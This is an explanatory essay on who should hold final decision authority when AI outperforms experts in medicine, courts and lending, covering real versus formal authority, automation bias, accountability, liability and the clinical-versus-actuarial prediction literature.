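# Who makes the final decision when AI outperforms experts, and how to measure AI's influence on it

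## What it means for a person to have the final decision

Final decision authority is the recognised right and duty to settle a case, including the right to reject an artificial intelligence (AI) system's recommendation. In medicine, law, finance and similar fields, a person usually holds that authority: a doctor signs the diagnosis, a judge sets the sentence, and a credit officer approves the loan. This custom began when that person was also the best available judge of the case, but AI now outperforms such experts on a growing number of tasks. Researchers, regulators and professional bodies disagree about whether the person should keep final authority, and about how much that authority matters when the person mostly follows the software.

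Doctors tend to find pancreatic cancer late, which is the main reason so few patients survive it. Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection*, compared an AI system with 68 radiologists from 12 countries on the CT scans of 391 patients, 144 of whom had the disease. They measured how likely the AI and the radiologists were to rate a patient with cancer as more suspicious than a patient without it. The AI scored 0.92 and the radiologists averaged 0.88. More than a third of these patients had cancer, a far higher share than radiologists normally see, and the team still has to test the system in live practice. Karolinska Institutet (2025), the Swedish medical university, quotes the researcher Dawid Rutkowski as planning to do so "with great caution and care".

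Suppose a hospital installs an AI system that outperforms the average radiologist at reading scans. One of the hospital's radiologists finds nothing on a scan, but the AI marks a tumour. She has to sign the report, so she must choose between her own reading and the AI's.

In American radiology today, a licensed physician must approve an AI's findings, so liability rests with the radiologist and not the software company, according to Medical Brief. In courts, judges decide bail and sentences, and they receive scores from risk-assessment software as advice. In lending, software decides many routine applications on its own, while a loan officer or credit committee approves the larger and more unusual ones. In investment, a fund manager is responsible for the portfolio even where algorithms choose and place the trades.

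### How a person and an AI can share a decision

The possible arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. When the AI is an adviser, nothing happens until the person acts. The software offers a finding, a score or a recommended treatment, and the person accepts or overrides it. An override is a final human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. The radiologist with the pancreatic scan works this way.

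The default can also be that the AI decides unless a person objects. The American Medical Association (AMA) describes such software in *CPT Appendix S*, part of its guidance for Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the code list that American doctors use to report and bill for their services. Level II software must give the doctor "a reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action", for instance by sending an alert. Level III software starts the treatment itself and continues until a doctor steps in. Silence counts as consent at both levels, so the records can be identical whether the doctor agreed or never looked.

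In other arrangements, the AI decides some cases and refers the rest. European breast screening programmes have every mammogram read twice, and the Berlin company Vara says around 97% turn out normal. In September 2026 Vara announced European certification for a system that reports the examinations it classes as clearly normal without a radiologist looking at them. Every other examination still goes to at least one radiologist. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that the company's headline study tested a different mode of use, so it is weak evidence for this one. People still make a decision under this arrangement, but only once, when they define what counts as "clearly normal". That definition then applies to every woman whose examination the AI puts in that category. If the AI classes a cancer as clearly normal, no radiologist can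 catch it at that screening.

Finally, an AI is autonomous when its output takes effect without a person approving that case. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a scheme for renewing existing prescriptions. A physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system prescribes by itself and reviewers sample about 10% of its prescriptions at random. In October 2026 the state went on to first prescriptions, for acne, with software from Nolla Health. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes oversight that loosens in three stages: a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with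 the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for twelve months and expressly withholds state endorsement of the technology.

One product can therefore go from adviser to autonomous AI within a few hundred patients. The physician can stop a bad prescription for any of the first hundred, but once review moves to a weekly sample, a patient may already be using the cream by the time the prescription is checked.

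A product's label is a poor guide to which arrangement a hospital has. The AMA revised its AI categories in May 2026, and its *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports 43 billing codes that use them, compared with a single AI code in 2021. But Level I of the AMA's "autonomous" class covers software whose recommendation takes effect only if a physician chooses to implement it, which makes the software an adviser.

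### Formal and real authority

A radiologist may sign every report but have little control over what most of them conclude. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. It considers companies and governments, where, for example, top executives may have the right to refuse a division's project but routinely approve it. In the paper's explanation, real authority depends on who knows more.

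In their model, a superior and a subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects. The superior learns which project suits her best with probability E, which rises with her effort. The subordinate learns which one suits him best with probability e. If the superior has learned this, she picks that project and can ignore the subordinate's advice. If only the subordinate has, she does best to approve his proposal, because choosing blind could leave her with a much worse project. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, although the superior always keeps the right to overrule him.

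Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that the radiologist is the superior and the AI is the subordinate. If she has time to form her own view on 20% of scans, and the AI gives a usable answer on 95%, then the AI has real authority over 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, of the scans, even though she signs all of them.

The same model gives the value of looking for oneself. Let B be the superior's gain from her best option, and let α be the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, which measures how far the two want the same thing. Before the cost of her effort, she expects

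E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Raising E from 0 to 1 therefore adds B × (1 − eα), which is about 7% of B when e is 0.95 and α is 0.98. The better the adviser, the less the superior gains by checking, so a busy person who stops checking at that point is behaving rationally. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate. They also mention that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they first get involved when the document arrives. A radiologist who opens a scan with the AI's finding already on the screen is in a similar position.

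The analogy is imperfect. In the model, a superior who investigates successfully learns the truth, but a radiologist who studies the scan for another ten minutes may still read it less accurately than the AI. That makes approval more tempting than the formula suggests. However, α may be lower than it looks, because software trained to find tumours does not account for whether a frail patient would survive the operation. A doctor who knows the patient may rightly decline to act on a correct finding.

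### Influence, and why agreement does not prove it

To learn how much real authority an AI has in practice, one has to compare two decisions, only one of which normally takes place. The AI's influence is the difference between the decision made with the AI and the one the same person would have made without it. Two patients show why agreement with the AI is not enough to establish it:

| | Radiologist without the AI | AI | Final report | Influence |
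|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | cancer | cancer | cancer | none |
| Patient 2 | no cancer | cancer | cancer | the AI reversed the decision |

The agreement rate, which is the share of final human decisions that match the AI's recommendation, is 100% here, but the AI changed only one of the two decisions. A hospital would normally keep the AI's finding and the final report, which are the same for both patients. The patients differ only in the first column, which nobody recorded.

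Disagreeing with the software does not prove independence either. For example, a lender who would have offered $10,000 unaided might offer $14,000 after seeing the software recommend $20,000. She has overridden the software but also moved 40% of the way towards its recommendation.

Researchers can measure an AI's influence by having people make decisions both with and without it. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* reports such a comparison for a condition in which one stretch of a child's bowel slides into the next. On abdominal X-rays, the AI caught 81.7% of cases. Three radiologists caught 49.7% without its help and 47.6% with it, so its advice barely changed the total they caught. Among children without the condition, the share the radiologists correctly cleared rose from 77.1% to 93% with the AI's help, mostly because one radiologist,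 who had cleared only 55% unaided, improved by 37.6 percentage points.

Three readers is a small sample, and steady totals can hide individual changes that cancel out. Still, the software strongly influenced the same readers in one kind of case and hardly at all in the other, and an average over all the cases would have obscured that difference.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

The AI's lead of 34 percentage points means that in at least a third of the readings of affected children, the radiologists had a correct warning available and did not act on it. One possible reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. The figures cannot establish this, since nobody offered the radiologists the same advice from a colleague, but psychologists have seen the tendency in many settings. People forgive an algorithm's mistakes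 less readily than a human's, even when the algorithm makes fewer, and some fear that they alone will be blamed for following software that turns out to be wrong. In some experiments, however, people preferred the algorithm's advice to a person's, which researchers call algorithm appreciation.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Much of the early research concerned aviation. When experimenters gave pilots a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine, every pilot shut it down. Psychologists call this an error of commission. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the AI left unmarked. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced power to idle, which suggests that asking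 experts how much they rely on AI may not measure their reliance accurately.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so neither following nor rejecting it is in itself a bias. A doctor's override rate alone does not show why she follows or rejects the AI. She may override it often because she dislikes algorithms or because she knows her patients well, and she may never override it because she is careless or because she has noticed that it is nearly always correct.

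### Three views of who should decide

Many specialists want humans to keep the final decision. Klenske reported that, in a debate on chest X-rays at the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologist Warren Gefter called fully autonomous reading "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future", arguing that current models are not accurate or reliable enough. This argument weakens as models improve. Others do not depend on accuracy, and the main one is that someone must be able to answer for the decision to the patient or defendant who has to live with it.

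Others would let AI make the decision wherever it does so better than people. Carey, in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, quotes a chest radiologist at the same debate who observed that no pathologist re-verifies an automated white blood cell count. That argument depends heavily on how similar a scan is to a blood count, which is a single number that a laboratory can check against a standard. A chest X-ray can show many findings at once. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Stanford, therefore told the session that autonomous reading could come once the software invents no findings, performs consistently across all types of findings, and operates under a clear legal framework.

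According to a third view, a signature does not prove who made the decision, though both camps tend to assume that the person who signs is the person who decides. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the signature shows who holds formal authority but does not establish who holds real authority. A hospital that keeps its radiologists may therefore have already handed much of the decision to AI without anyone choosing to, and it cannot know how much until it measures. One proposed measure is the Human-AI Gap, which scores people's decisions against those of a superior AI and tracks the difference over time.

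## The case for keeping the final decision with a person

People defend a human final decision with two arguments, which better AI affects differently. The accountability argument is that someone must answer for the decision, even if that person adds nothing to its accuracy. The knowledge argument is that people know things the AI does not, so their involvement improves the decision. If a hospital counted errors with and without its doctors' involvement and found no improvement, that would refute the knowledge argument but not the accountability argument.

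### Owning the risk

The physicians Andrew Parsons, of the University of Virginia, and Adam Rodman, of Harvard, made the medical case for accountability in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2026. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases and health records, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Their argument concerns managing the patient after the diagnosis. When a doctor chooses tests, treatments and follow-up, she also chooses which risks the patient should accept, and Parsons and Rodman deny that this choice has a single correct answer.

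Even when the AI is right about a pancreatic tumour, two patients with the same scans and odds could rightly receive different care. Suppose the patient is 84 with a weak heart. An operation might give him several more years, or it might kill him within a week. Some patients would take that chance, while others would rather spend their remaining time at home. If a guideline recommends surgery, a doctor who sends her patient home departs from it, and "someone must answer for that deviation", as Parsons and Rodman put it.

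According to this argument, a clinician who signs off on a decision owns it only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in how it turns out. The hypothetical radiologist who had time to form her own view on 20% of scans would own at most 20% of the reports she signs. A hospital that cites this argument for keeping its doctors therefore has to give them time to think.

They argue partly that having a stake in the outcome changes how a clinician decides. A clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and one who expects to see the patient again considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things go badly. This is plausible, but evidence could count against it. Fear of blame makes some doctors careful and leads others to order needless tests. Developers can also train software to give great weight to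 bad outcomes, even though it has nothing to lose. If accountability mattered only because it led to better decisions, this would just be another form of the knowledge argument, and better AI would undermine it just as easily.

Even without the claim about behaviour, there is still a reason to leave the final decision to the doctor. When the operation goes wrong, the man's family can ask her what she knew, what else she considered and why she thought the risk worth taking. They can also complain to the board that licenses her. An AI can generate reasons on request, but it has no licence to lose and would give up nothing by apologising.

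### Judgment by someone who could be judged

In criminal courts, the accountability argument takes a different form, because the person who bears the consequences has not consented to the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) base their defence of human judges on what they call role-reversibility. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should themselves be liable to face decisions of the same kind, so that judge and judged could always have been in each other's place. They do not rely on the usual defence, that human judges catch errors machines miss, because they expect it to "wear thin as technology evolves".

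Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict could one day face a charge under the same law, before a jury drawn in the same way. This matters even if she judges evidence no better than a machine, because the point is for equals to judge one another. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that role-reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Software could be set to shorten some sentences, so their claim may be that a shorter sentence counts as mercy only when it comes from someone who might have needed mercy herself.

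Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversal, where judges are subject to their own rulings, serves other goals that a legal system with AI judges might achieve differently. For example, it gives judges a reason not to make cruel rulings. An AI judge would also need a check against cruelty, but perhaps a different one. The dispute is over whether role-reversal is a safeguard, which a better one could replace, or part of what it means for equals to judge each other.

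Even if Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are right about that, their argument covers only some decisions. It fits a jury well but a judge less well, since a wealthy judge runs little risk of being sentenced for shoplifting. A bank that refuses a loan is not exercising democratic authority, so the argument gives little reason to leave the decision to a loan officer.

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) separates questions of fact from questions of what is right. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, and he writes that if an AI were demonstrably better at answering it, "you would take the AI in a second". He reserves questions of what is right for people, especially where values conflict, as when one neighbour wants to play music and another wants quiet.

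Many decisions involve both kinds of question. A judge at a bail hearing must estimate how likely the defendant is to commit another offence, which is a question of fact, and decide how high that likelihood must be to justify jailing someone who hasn't been convicted, which is a question of justice. Schneier imagines people working out the rules while machines apply them and return the hard cases. This division of work is a problem for anyone who wants a person to decide every case. If a legislature can set the acceptable level of risk in advance, as Vara's definition of "clearly normal" does for mammograms, software can apply it to each defendant without a judge.

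Another difficulty, which one of Schneier's readers raised in the comments, is that the line between facts and values could mean either that people are better at questions of value or that society should be cautious about handing such questions to AI. The first is another claim about performance, and someone may eventually build a system that does better. Caution is a more durable reason because it does not depend on people outperforming AI. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2023) also object to concluding that human judgment should be replaced because it is flawed. They argue that this reasoning leaves out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

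### Whether people have a right to a human decision

A stronger claim is that a defendant or applicant has a right to a human decision even if the machine would treat her better. European data protection law already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, but this doesn't settle whether such a right is morally justified. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) examined the possible reasons for one in state decisions such as bail and welfare, where those reasons seem strongest. He found that none of them supports a general right.

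Huq began with accuracy. American courts judge the accuracy of a whole procedure, and they accept some wrong decisions if the procedure keeps the risk of error low enough. Huq argued that where people and software can both do a task, the software will often make fewer errors overall. He cited research which found that using an algorithm instead of judges to decide which defendants charged with domestic violence to release could cut the rate of repeat offending among those released, from 20% to 10%. By this standard, a right to an accurate decision might mean a right to have the software decide.

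People may also want to take part in decisions about themselves, whatever the result. Huq doubted that the law gives this interest much independent weight. The constitutional right to counsel, for instance, mostly protects a defendant's choice of a lawyer to speak for him, and a defendant who represents himself has to follow strict rules. Huq also considered the view that a state earns its citizens' allegiance by letting them take part as equals. He did not find it compelling, but admitted that he lacked a complete response. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument starts from a similar idea about democratic equality, so Huq's article does not refute it.

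Another complaint is that a machine's decision about a person rests on statistics about other people. Huq pointed out that human judges generalise too. He accepted that using such evidence weakens deterrence, since a punishment that someone would receive whatever he did gives him no reason to behave. But deterring crime is the state's interest, so weaker deterrence is an odd basis for a defendant's personal right.

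Finally, Huq considered how automation affects society as a whole. Requiring a person for every decision slows the state down, which may be valuable when the decision is whether to launch a drone strike. Human discretion also leaves room for the law to change. Huq took these benefits seriously but thought governments could secure them through well-designed institutions, without relying on individuals to invoke a right. He instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning at least that the software does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards.

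Other lawyers have reached similar conclusions. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, and suggests that the public may in time demand decisions by AI. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers justifications for that right from accuracy to dignity and concludes that it has failed on all of them. He still wants people involved, but "before, after, and above the loop". For instance, people at a welfare agency might choose the criteria, hear appeals and supervise the software, while the software decides each claim.

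A right that fails this philosophical test could still become law. In Shany's (2023) account, people have justified new human rights by pointing to broad political support, as well as to moral claims and an analysis of the problem the right is meant to solve.

Huq also excluded decisions with an ethical component from his conclusion, "at least until it is possible to settle morals by machine", and he thought many questions in civil and criminal trials have one. The treatment choices that Parsons and Rodman describe have one too. His argument is therefore a good one against a right to a human decision in every case, but a much weaker one against leaving the final decision with a person in the cases that defenders of human judgment care about most.

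### What the person knows and the AI does not

An example that the psychologist Paul Meehl discussed in the 1950s illustrates the knowledge argument. Suppose a formula predicts, correctly nine times out of ten, whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. You then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so you should ignore it and predict that he will stay at home. Meehl made this exception even though he argued that statistical predictions usually match or beat those of experts.

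An AI may lack information that should change a decision, which is known as the "broken leg" problem, for several reasons. Clinical notes are short summaries written by busy people, so they leave out some facts, such as a daughter's remark in the corridor that her father stopped taking his tablets a month ago. They may also omit the patient's aims, such as a preference for going home over having surgery. Some combinations of illness are so rare that the AI's training data contain few or no examples. Parsons and Rodman point out that guidelines and trials favour the populations that researchers have studied, and that real patients often fall outside them.

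Huq recounts a case from outside medicine, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost her chance of federal housing assistance when an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one person looked into the result. The case shows why people matter, but Taylor needed someone with the power to correct the mistake. An appeal to a person would have given her that, even if software still made every first decision.

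How much the broken-leg argument supports depends on whether people can tell a broken leg from a hunch. Imagine an AI that makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A doctor knows a decisive fact in 10 of those 50 cases. If she overrides the AI only there, the number of errors falls to 40. Now suppose that she also overrides it in 30 cases that merely feel unusual, and that the AI was right in 24 of them. She corrects 6 more errors but adds 24 new ones:

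50 − 10 − 6 + 24 = 58.

The doctor and the AI together now make more errors than the AI would alone, even though the doctor knew something important in 10 cases. When there are only two options and all errors are equally harmful, overrides help only if more than half of the recommendations people reject are wrong. Here, 16 of the 40 were wrong. These numbers are hypothetical, and trials of real overrides have to show whether more than half of the recommendations that doctors and judges reject are wrong.

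An AI may also have information that the doctor lacks. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, argued in September 2026 that a patient's record can run to a thousand pages, which an AI can read but a doctor with six minutes for a visit cannot. The doctor may know about a broken leg but not about the allergy that the AI found on page 700. The AMA has drawn attention to a worse situation, in which the AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor cannot tell that information is missing or out of date because she cannot check what the AI used.

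A person can also contribute what she knows without making the final decision. The doctor can tell the AI about the broken leg, and the AI can change its prediction. Defenders of human judgment can reply that she first has to see that the fact matters, and that the AI may not handle it properly. This is a reasonable objection today, but it is likely to weaken because patients increasingly talk to AI directly. Some may confide in it more readily than in a doctor. Huq mentions users of the therapy chatbot Woebot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

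### What physicians' organisations want

Physicians' organisations used both arguments during 2026, as people made bolder claims for medical AI. In June, the AMA adopted a policy that physician oversight is essential whenever AI is used in patient care. In August, it published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society on the responsibilities physicians should keep. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) starts from the premise that medicine must evolve with the technology while physicians preserve the profession's core responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of the technology.

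That same week, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that AI is, or soon will be, better than doctors at much of their work, and that a doctor's involvement may make the results worse. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied in an interview with Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, and he said that performing a diagnostic test is not practising medicine. His point about diagnosis resembles Parsons and Rodman's position, since he concedes that software may do better on the test and places the doctor's role in what follows. His point about chest pain is a guess about what patients want, and their wishes may change if AI treatment proves safer.

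At the end of September, the AMA and five other bodies representing family doctors, paediatricians, obstetricians, internists and surgeons issued a joint statement. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the statement came a day after Kennedy told an audience that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". An OpenAI executive said at the same event that it was already malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI. The organisations objected that such claims "diminish physician expertise" and could undermine patients' trust. They said that physicians consider patients in context, exercise judgment and "take responsibility for the care they provide".

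That last phrase sums up the accountability argument. Within six weeks, the AMA asked legislators to limit the potential cost of this responsibility.

### Who should pay when the AI is wrong

Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, writes that the liability framework the AMA set out in the autumn divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also objects to indemnification clauses, in which a customer agrees to cover a vendor's losses. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's reasoning that doctors do not control many of the choices made in building and installing these tools, so nobody should expect them to be the barrier between an AI's errors and patients.

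In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA would place responsibility on manufacturers and vendors, and on hospitals or insurers that require the use of a particular product. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. The AMA had already asked the federal government in 2025 to limit physicians' liability for AI errors, and MedTech Dive reported an earlier policy under which developers should be responsible for problems because they are best placed to manage them.

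Giving physicians the final decision can protect a tool's developer from liability. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Any vendor can write such a clause, whether or not the doctor has the time or information to catch a mistake.

The request still creates a problem for the accountability argument. Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician's ownership is real only if she has a stake in the outcome. If a law removes that stake whenever she follows the software, it removes part of the reason for having her decide. A speaker on an AMA panel took a stricter position than the November policy, saying that physicians who use AI "should understand they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel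 calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*.

The best reply distinguishes a hidden defect from a bad choice. If a hip implant breaks because of a fault in the metal, the manufacturer should pay, but the surgeon is still responsible for choosing to operate. Likewise, a doctor who could not have known that the AI was using an old diagnosis should not be held responsible for its mistake, but she should be held responsible for recommending surgery to a man who did not want it. Malpractice insurers also already pay most of the damages doctors owe to injured patients, and those doctors can still lose their reputations and licences. Narrow protection for doctors is therefore consistent with accountability.

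The difficult cases lie between these two. Suppose the radiologist thinks the pancreatic scan is normal but defers to the AI, and a needless biopsy injures the patient. She used the software as intended, and nothing about its inputs was hidden from her. Her right to reject the recommendation was supposed to matter in this situation. If the law shields her from liability here, the accountability argument no longer explains why she has the final decision.

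Such a shield might also change what she decides. If she were protected when she followed the AI but faced an ordinary malpractice claim when she wrongly overrode it, she would have a reason to follow it against her own judgment. She would still have formal authority over the decision, but the law would have moved the real authority to the AI. At present, liability can instead discourage her from following the AI. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told a podcast that a doctor who departs from the accepted standard of care on an AI's advice, with a bad result, has by definition violated that standard. Littrell quotes him as predicting that AI will eventually become the standard of care. A doctor might then face more risk by ignoring the AI than by following it.

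### Whether an institution could answer instead

A critic might ask why a doctor must answer for AI's mistakes if manufacturers and hospitals can pay for them. A company can pay larger damages than a doctor, and when it corrects a fault in its software, every later patient benefits. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts increasingly hold the companies behind an AI system, including those that deploy it, responsible for its behaviour. The AMA assumes in its own proposals that companies can bear this responsibility.

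Defenders of a human decision can point to the Alabama case, where the contract freed the developer from liability, and to the difficulty of proving fault in an opaque model. These are serious problems, but legislators could address them by banning such contract terms or requiring companies to carry insurance. They are reasons to reform liability law, and after that reform they would not justify leaving the final decision to a doctor in every case.

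If an AI chose surgery for the 84-year-old and he died on the operating table, the company could compensate his widow and explain how the system worked. But however good the software was, nobody could tell her that they had talked to him, understood what he wanted and judged the risk worth taking. Accountability is a good reason to have a person who knew the patient make that kind of decision. It is much less of a reason to have a person decide on a white blood cell count, or on a mammogram that the AI can clear more reliably than a radiologist, because neither result depends on what the patient wants. For those, a laboratory director who answers for the whole system seems enough.

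Even where the accountability argument applies, it has to be weighed against any harm from keeping doctors in charge. If doing so led to more deaths, the policy that gave some families an explanation would also cause other families to lose someone. The argument doesn't establish how many avoidable deaths an explanation is worth. Meeting Parsons and Rodman's condition that the clinician must still reason about the decision also takes time.

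### The interest of the profession

Physicians earn their living from work that AI might take over, so a critic can fairly ask whether their organisations would defend physicians' role regardless of the evidence. The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society seem to have anticipated this criticism, as they write in their framework that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today" (quoted in Advisory Board, 2026). This is somewhat reassuring, but the responsibilities they want physicians to keep are broad enough to cover almost any task. In November the AMA also adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

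Others in the debate have interests too. Khosla invests in technology companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor the event where Kennedy praised AI's second opinions. An interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's case for human jurors does not protect a profession, because jurors are members of the public.

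The accountability argument calls for a decision-maker who understands the choice, cares how it turns out and can explain it afterwards. If AI supplies most of the medical expertise, a specially trained nurse might meet that description as well as a physician. And when the choice is about which risks to accept, the patient has the greatest stake. Parsons and Rodman envisage doctors working with patients on hard choices, and many patients who are frightened, confused or unconscious need someone to help them or decide for them. But when a patient can understand the options, the argument supports giving the final decision to the patient more clearly than to the doctor.

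## The case for letting AI decide where it does better

People who would let AI decide also start from the premise that the patient, defendant or applicant should get the best decision available. They argue that AI now decides better than experts on some tasks, and that giving a person a veto on those tasks makes the final decisions worse, because she rejects more good recommendations than bad ones. They conclude that the veto leads to lost lives in hospitals, lost liberty in courts and lost money in banks.

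Suppose software misreads 4% of 100,000 scans, and the error rate rises to 5% when radiologists can overrule it, which adds 1,000 mistakes. The hospital would have to tell those 1,000 patients that it had a correct reading but let a radiologist overrule it.

Defenders of human judgment can argue that patients should get more than accuracy, which is the accountability argument. They can also point out that even when the AI is much more accurate than a doctor on average, most of the recommendations she rejects may be wrong. The AI's higher average accuracy therefore doesn't prove that her veto does harm. Proving that would require evidence about how people combine their own judgment with a better predictor's, which psychologists began collecting long before modern AI.

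### Formulas against experts

Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of making a prediction from the same facts. A clinician can weigh a person's history and test scores in her head, or a clerk can enter them into a formula fitted to earlier cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In nearly all of them, the formula predicted at least as well as the clinician.

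By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl published *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, there were nearly 100 such studies, with much the same result. In one that the paper describes, a rule for detecting brain dysfunction from test scores was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians with the same scores were right in 58%, and in 75% once they also saw the rule's answer. They would have been right more often if they had followed the rule every time.

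They explained that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, whereas a clinician's answer varies with fatigue and the cases she has seen recently. Statisticians also set the formula's weights from known outcomes. Clinicians often never learn how their predictions turned out, so they have little chance to correct how they weigh the facts.

The psychologist William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Mechanical predictions, such as those made by a formula, were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many studies, then, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper. The experts' experience made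 no clear difference. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person, although an interview might be expected to reveal important facts that a formula misses.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that group statistics are relevant to decisions about individuals, despite the common objection that they describe only groups. Their example was Russian roulette. Someone who has to play once, and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five, would not call the choice arbitrary just because the event is unique.

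Experts kept making the decisions anyway. Some did not know about the research, and others feared for their jobs or found it dehumanising to reduce a patient to a score. A better reason was that each formula answered only one narrow question, so a clinic would have needed hundreds. Someone also still had to examine the patient and turn the findings into numbers, which was most of the work. An average advantage of 10% may not have seemed worth the effort. Language models weaken these practical reasons because one system can read ordinary notes and answer many kinds of question.

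### The essay on physicians who drag AI down

In August 2026, *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by Emanuel, Vinod Khosla, Abe Baker-Butler and Neal Khosla. They expect AI alone to provide better care than doctors with AI in cognitive work, which they define as taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They oppose the physician Robert Wachter's prediction that doctors with AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

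*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), in *Medical Economics*, argues that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also beats the two together, so a doctor who corrects the AI is likely to make its decisions worse. The evidence cited includes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. The article attributes this to algorithm aversion, which it says is strongest among highly trained experts, and to deskilling, a decline in what experts can do unaided after they have worked with AI. If deskilling is real, a doctor's veto becomes less useful the longer she works with the software. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, also notes that on complex medical reasoning, AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI, but cautions that such studies do not capture the breadth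 or depth of clinical practice.

One of their examples is adjusting insulin doses, a decision that patients face every few days. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it. The software may have done better largely because it was available between appointments. Doctors might have done as well if they could speak to every patient each morning, although no health system could afford that.

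Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases and that some recent studies still found that physicians matched or beat AI. Owens quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", so they do not ask hospitals to remove doctors now. Two of the four also have money at stake, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it.

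Physicians reacted angrily, according to the physician Vinay Prasad, who considers the central claim "absolutely possible". In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji sees medicine's decades of work on quality improvement as a reason for caution. Caution seems right, if only because a correct diagnosis is just one step in care, and patients do not always live longer when one step improves. Emanuel and colleagues also cite chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the board and a clear definition of winning, while an AI that recommends surgery for an 84-year-old may have no information about his circumstances or which outcome he would prefer.

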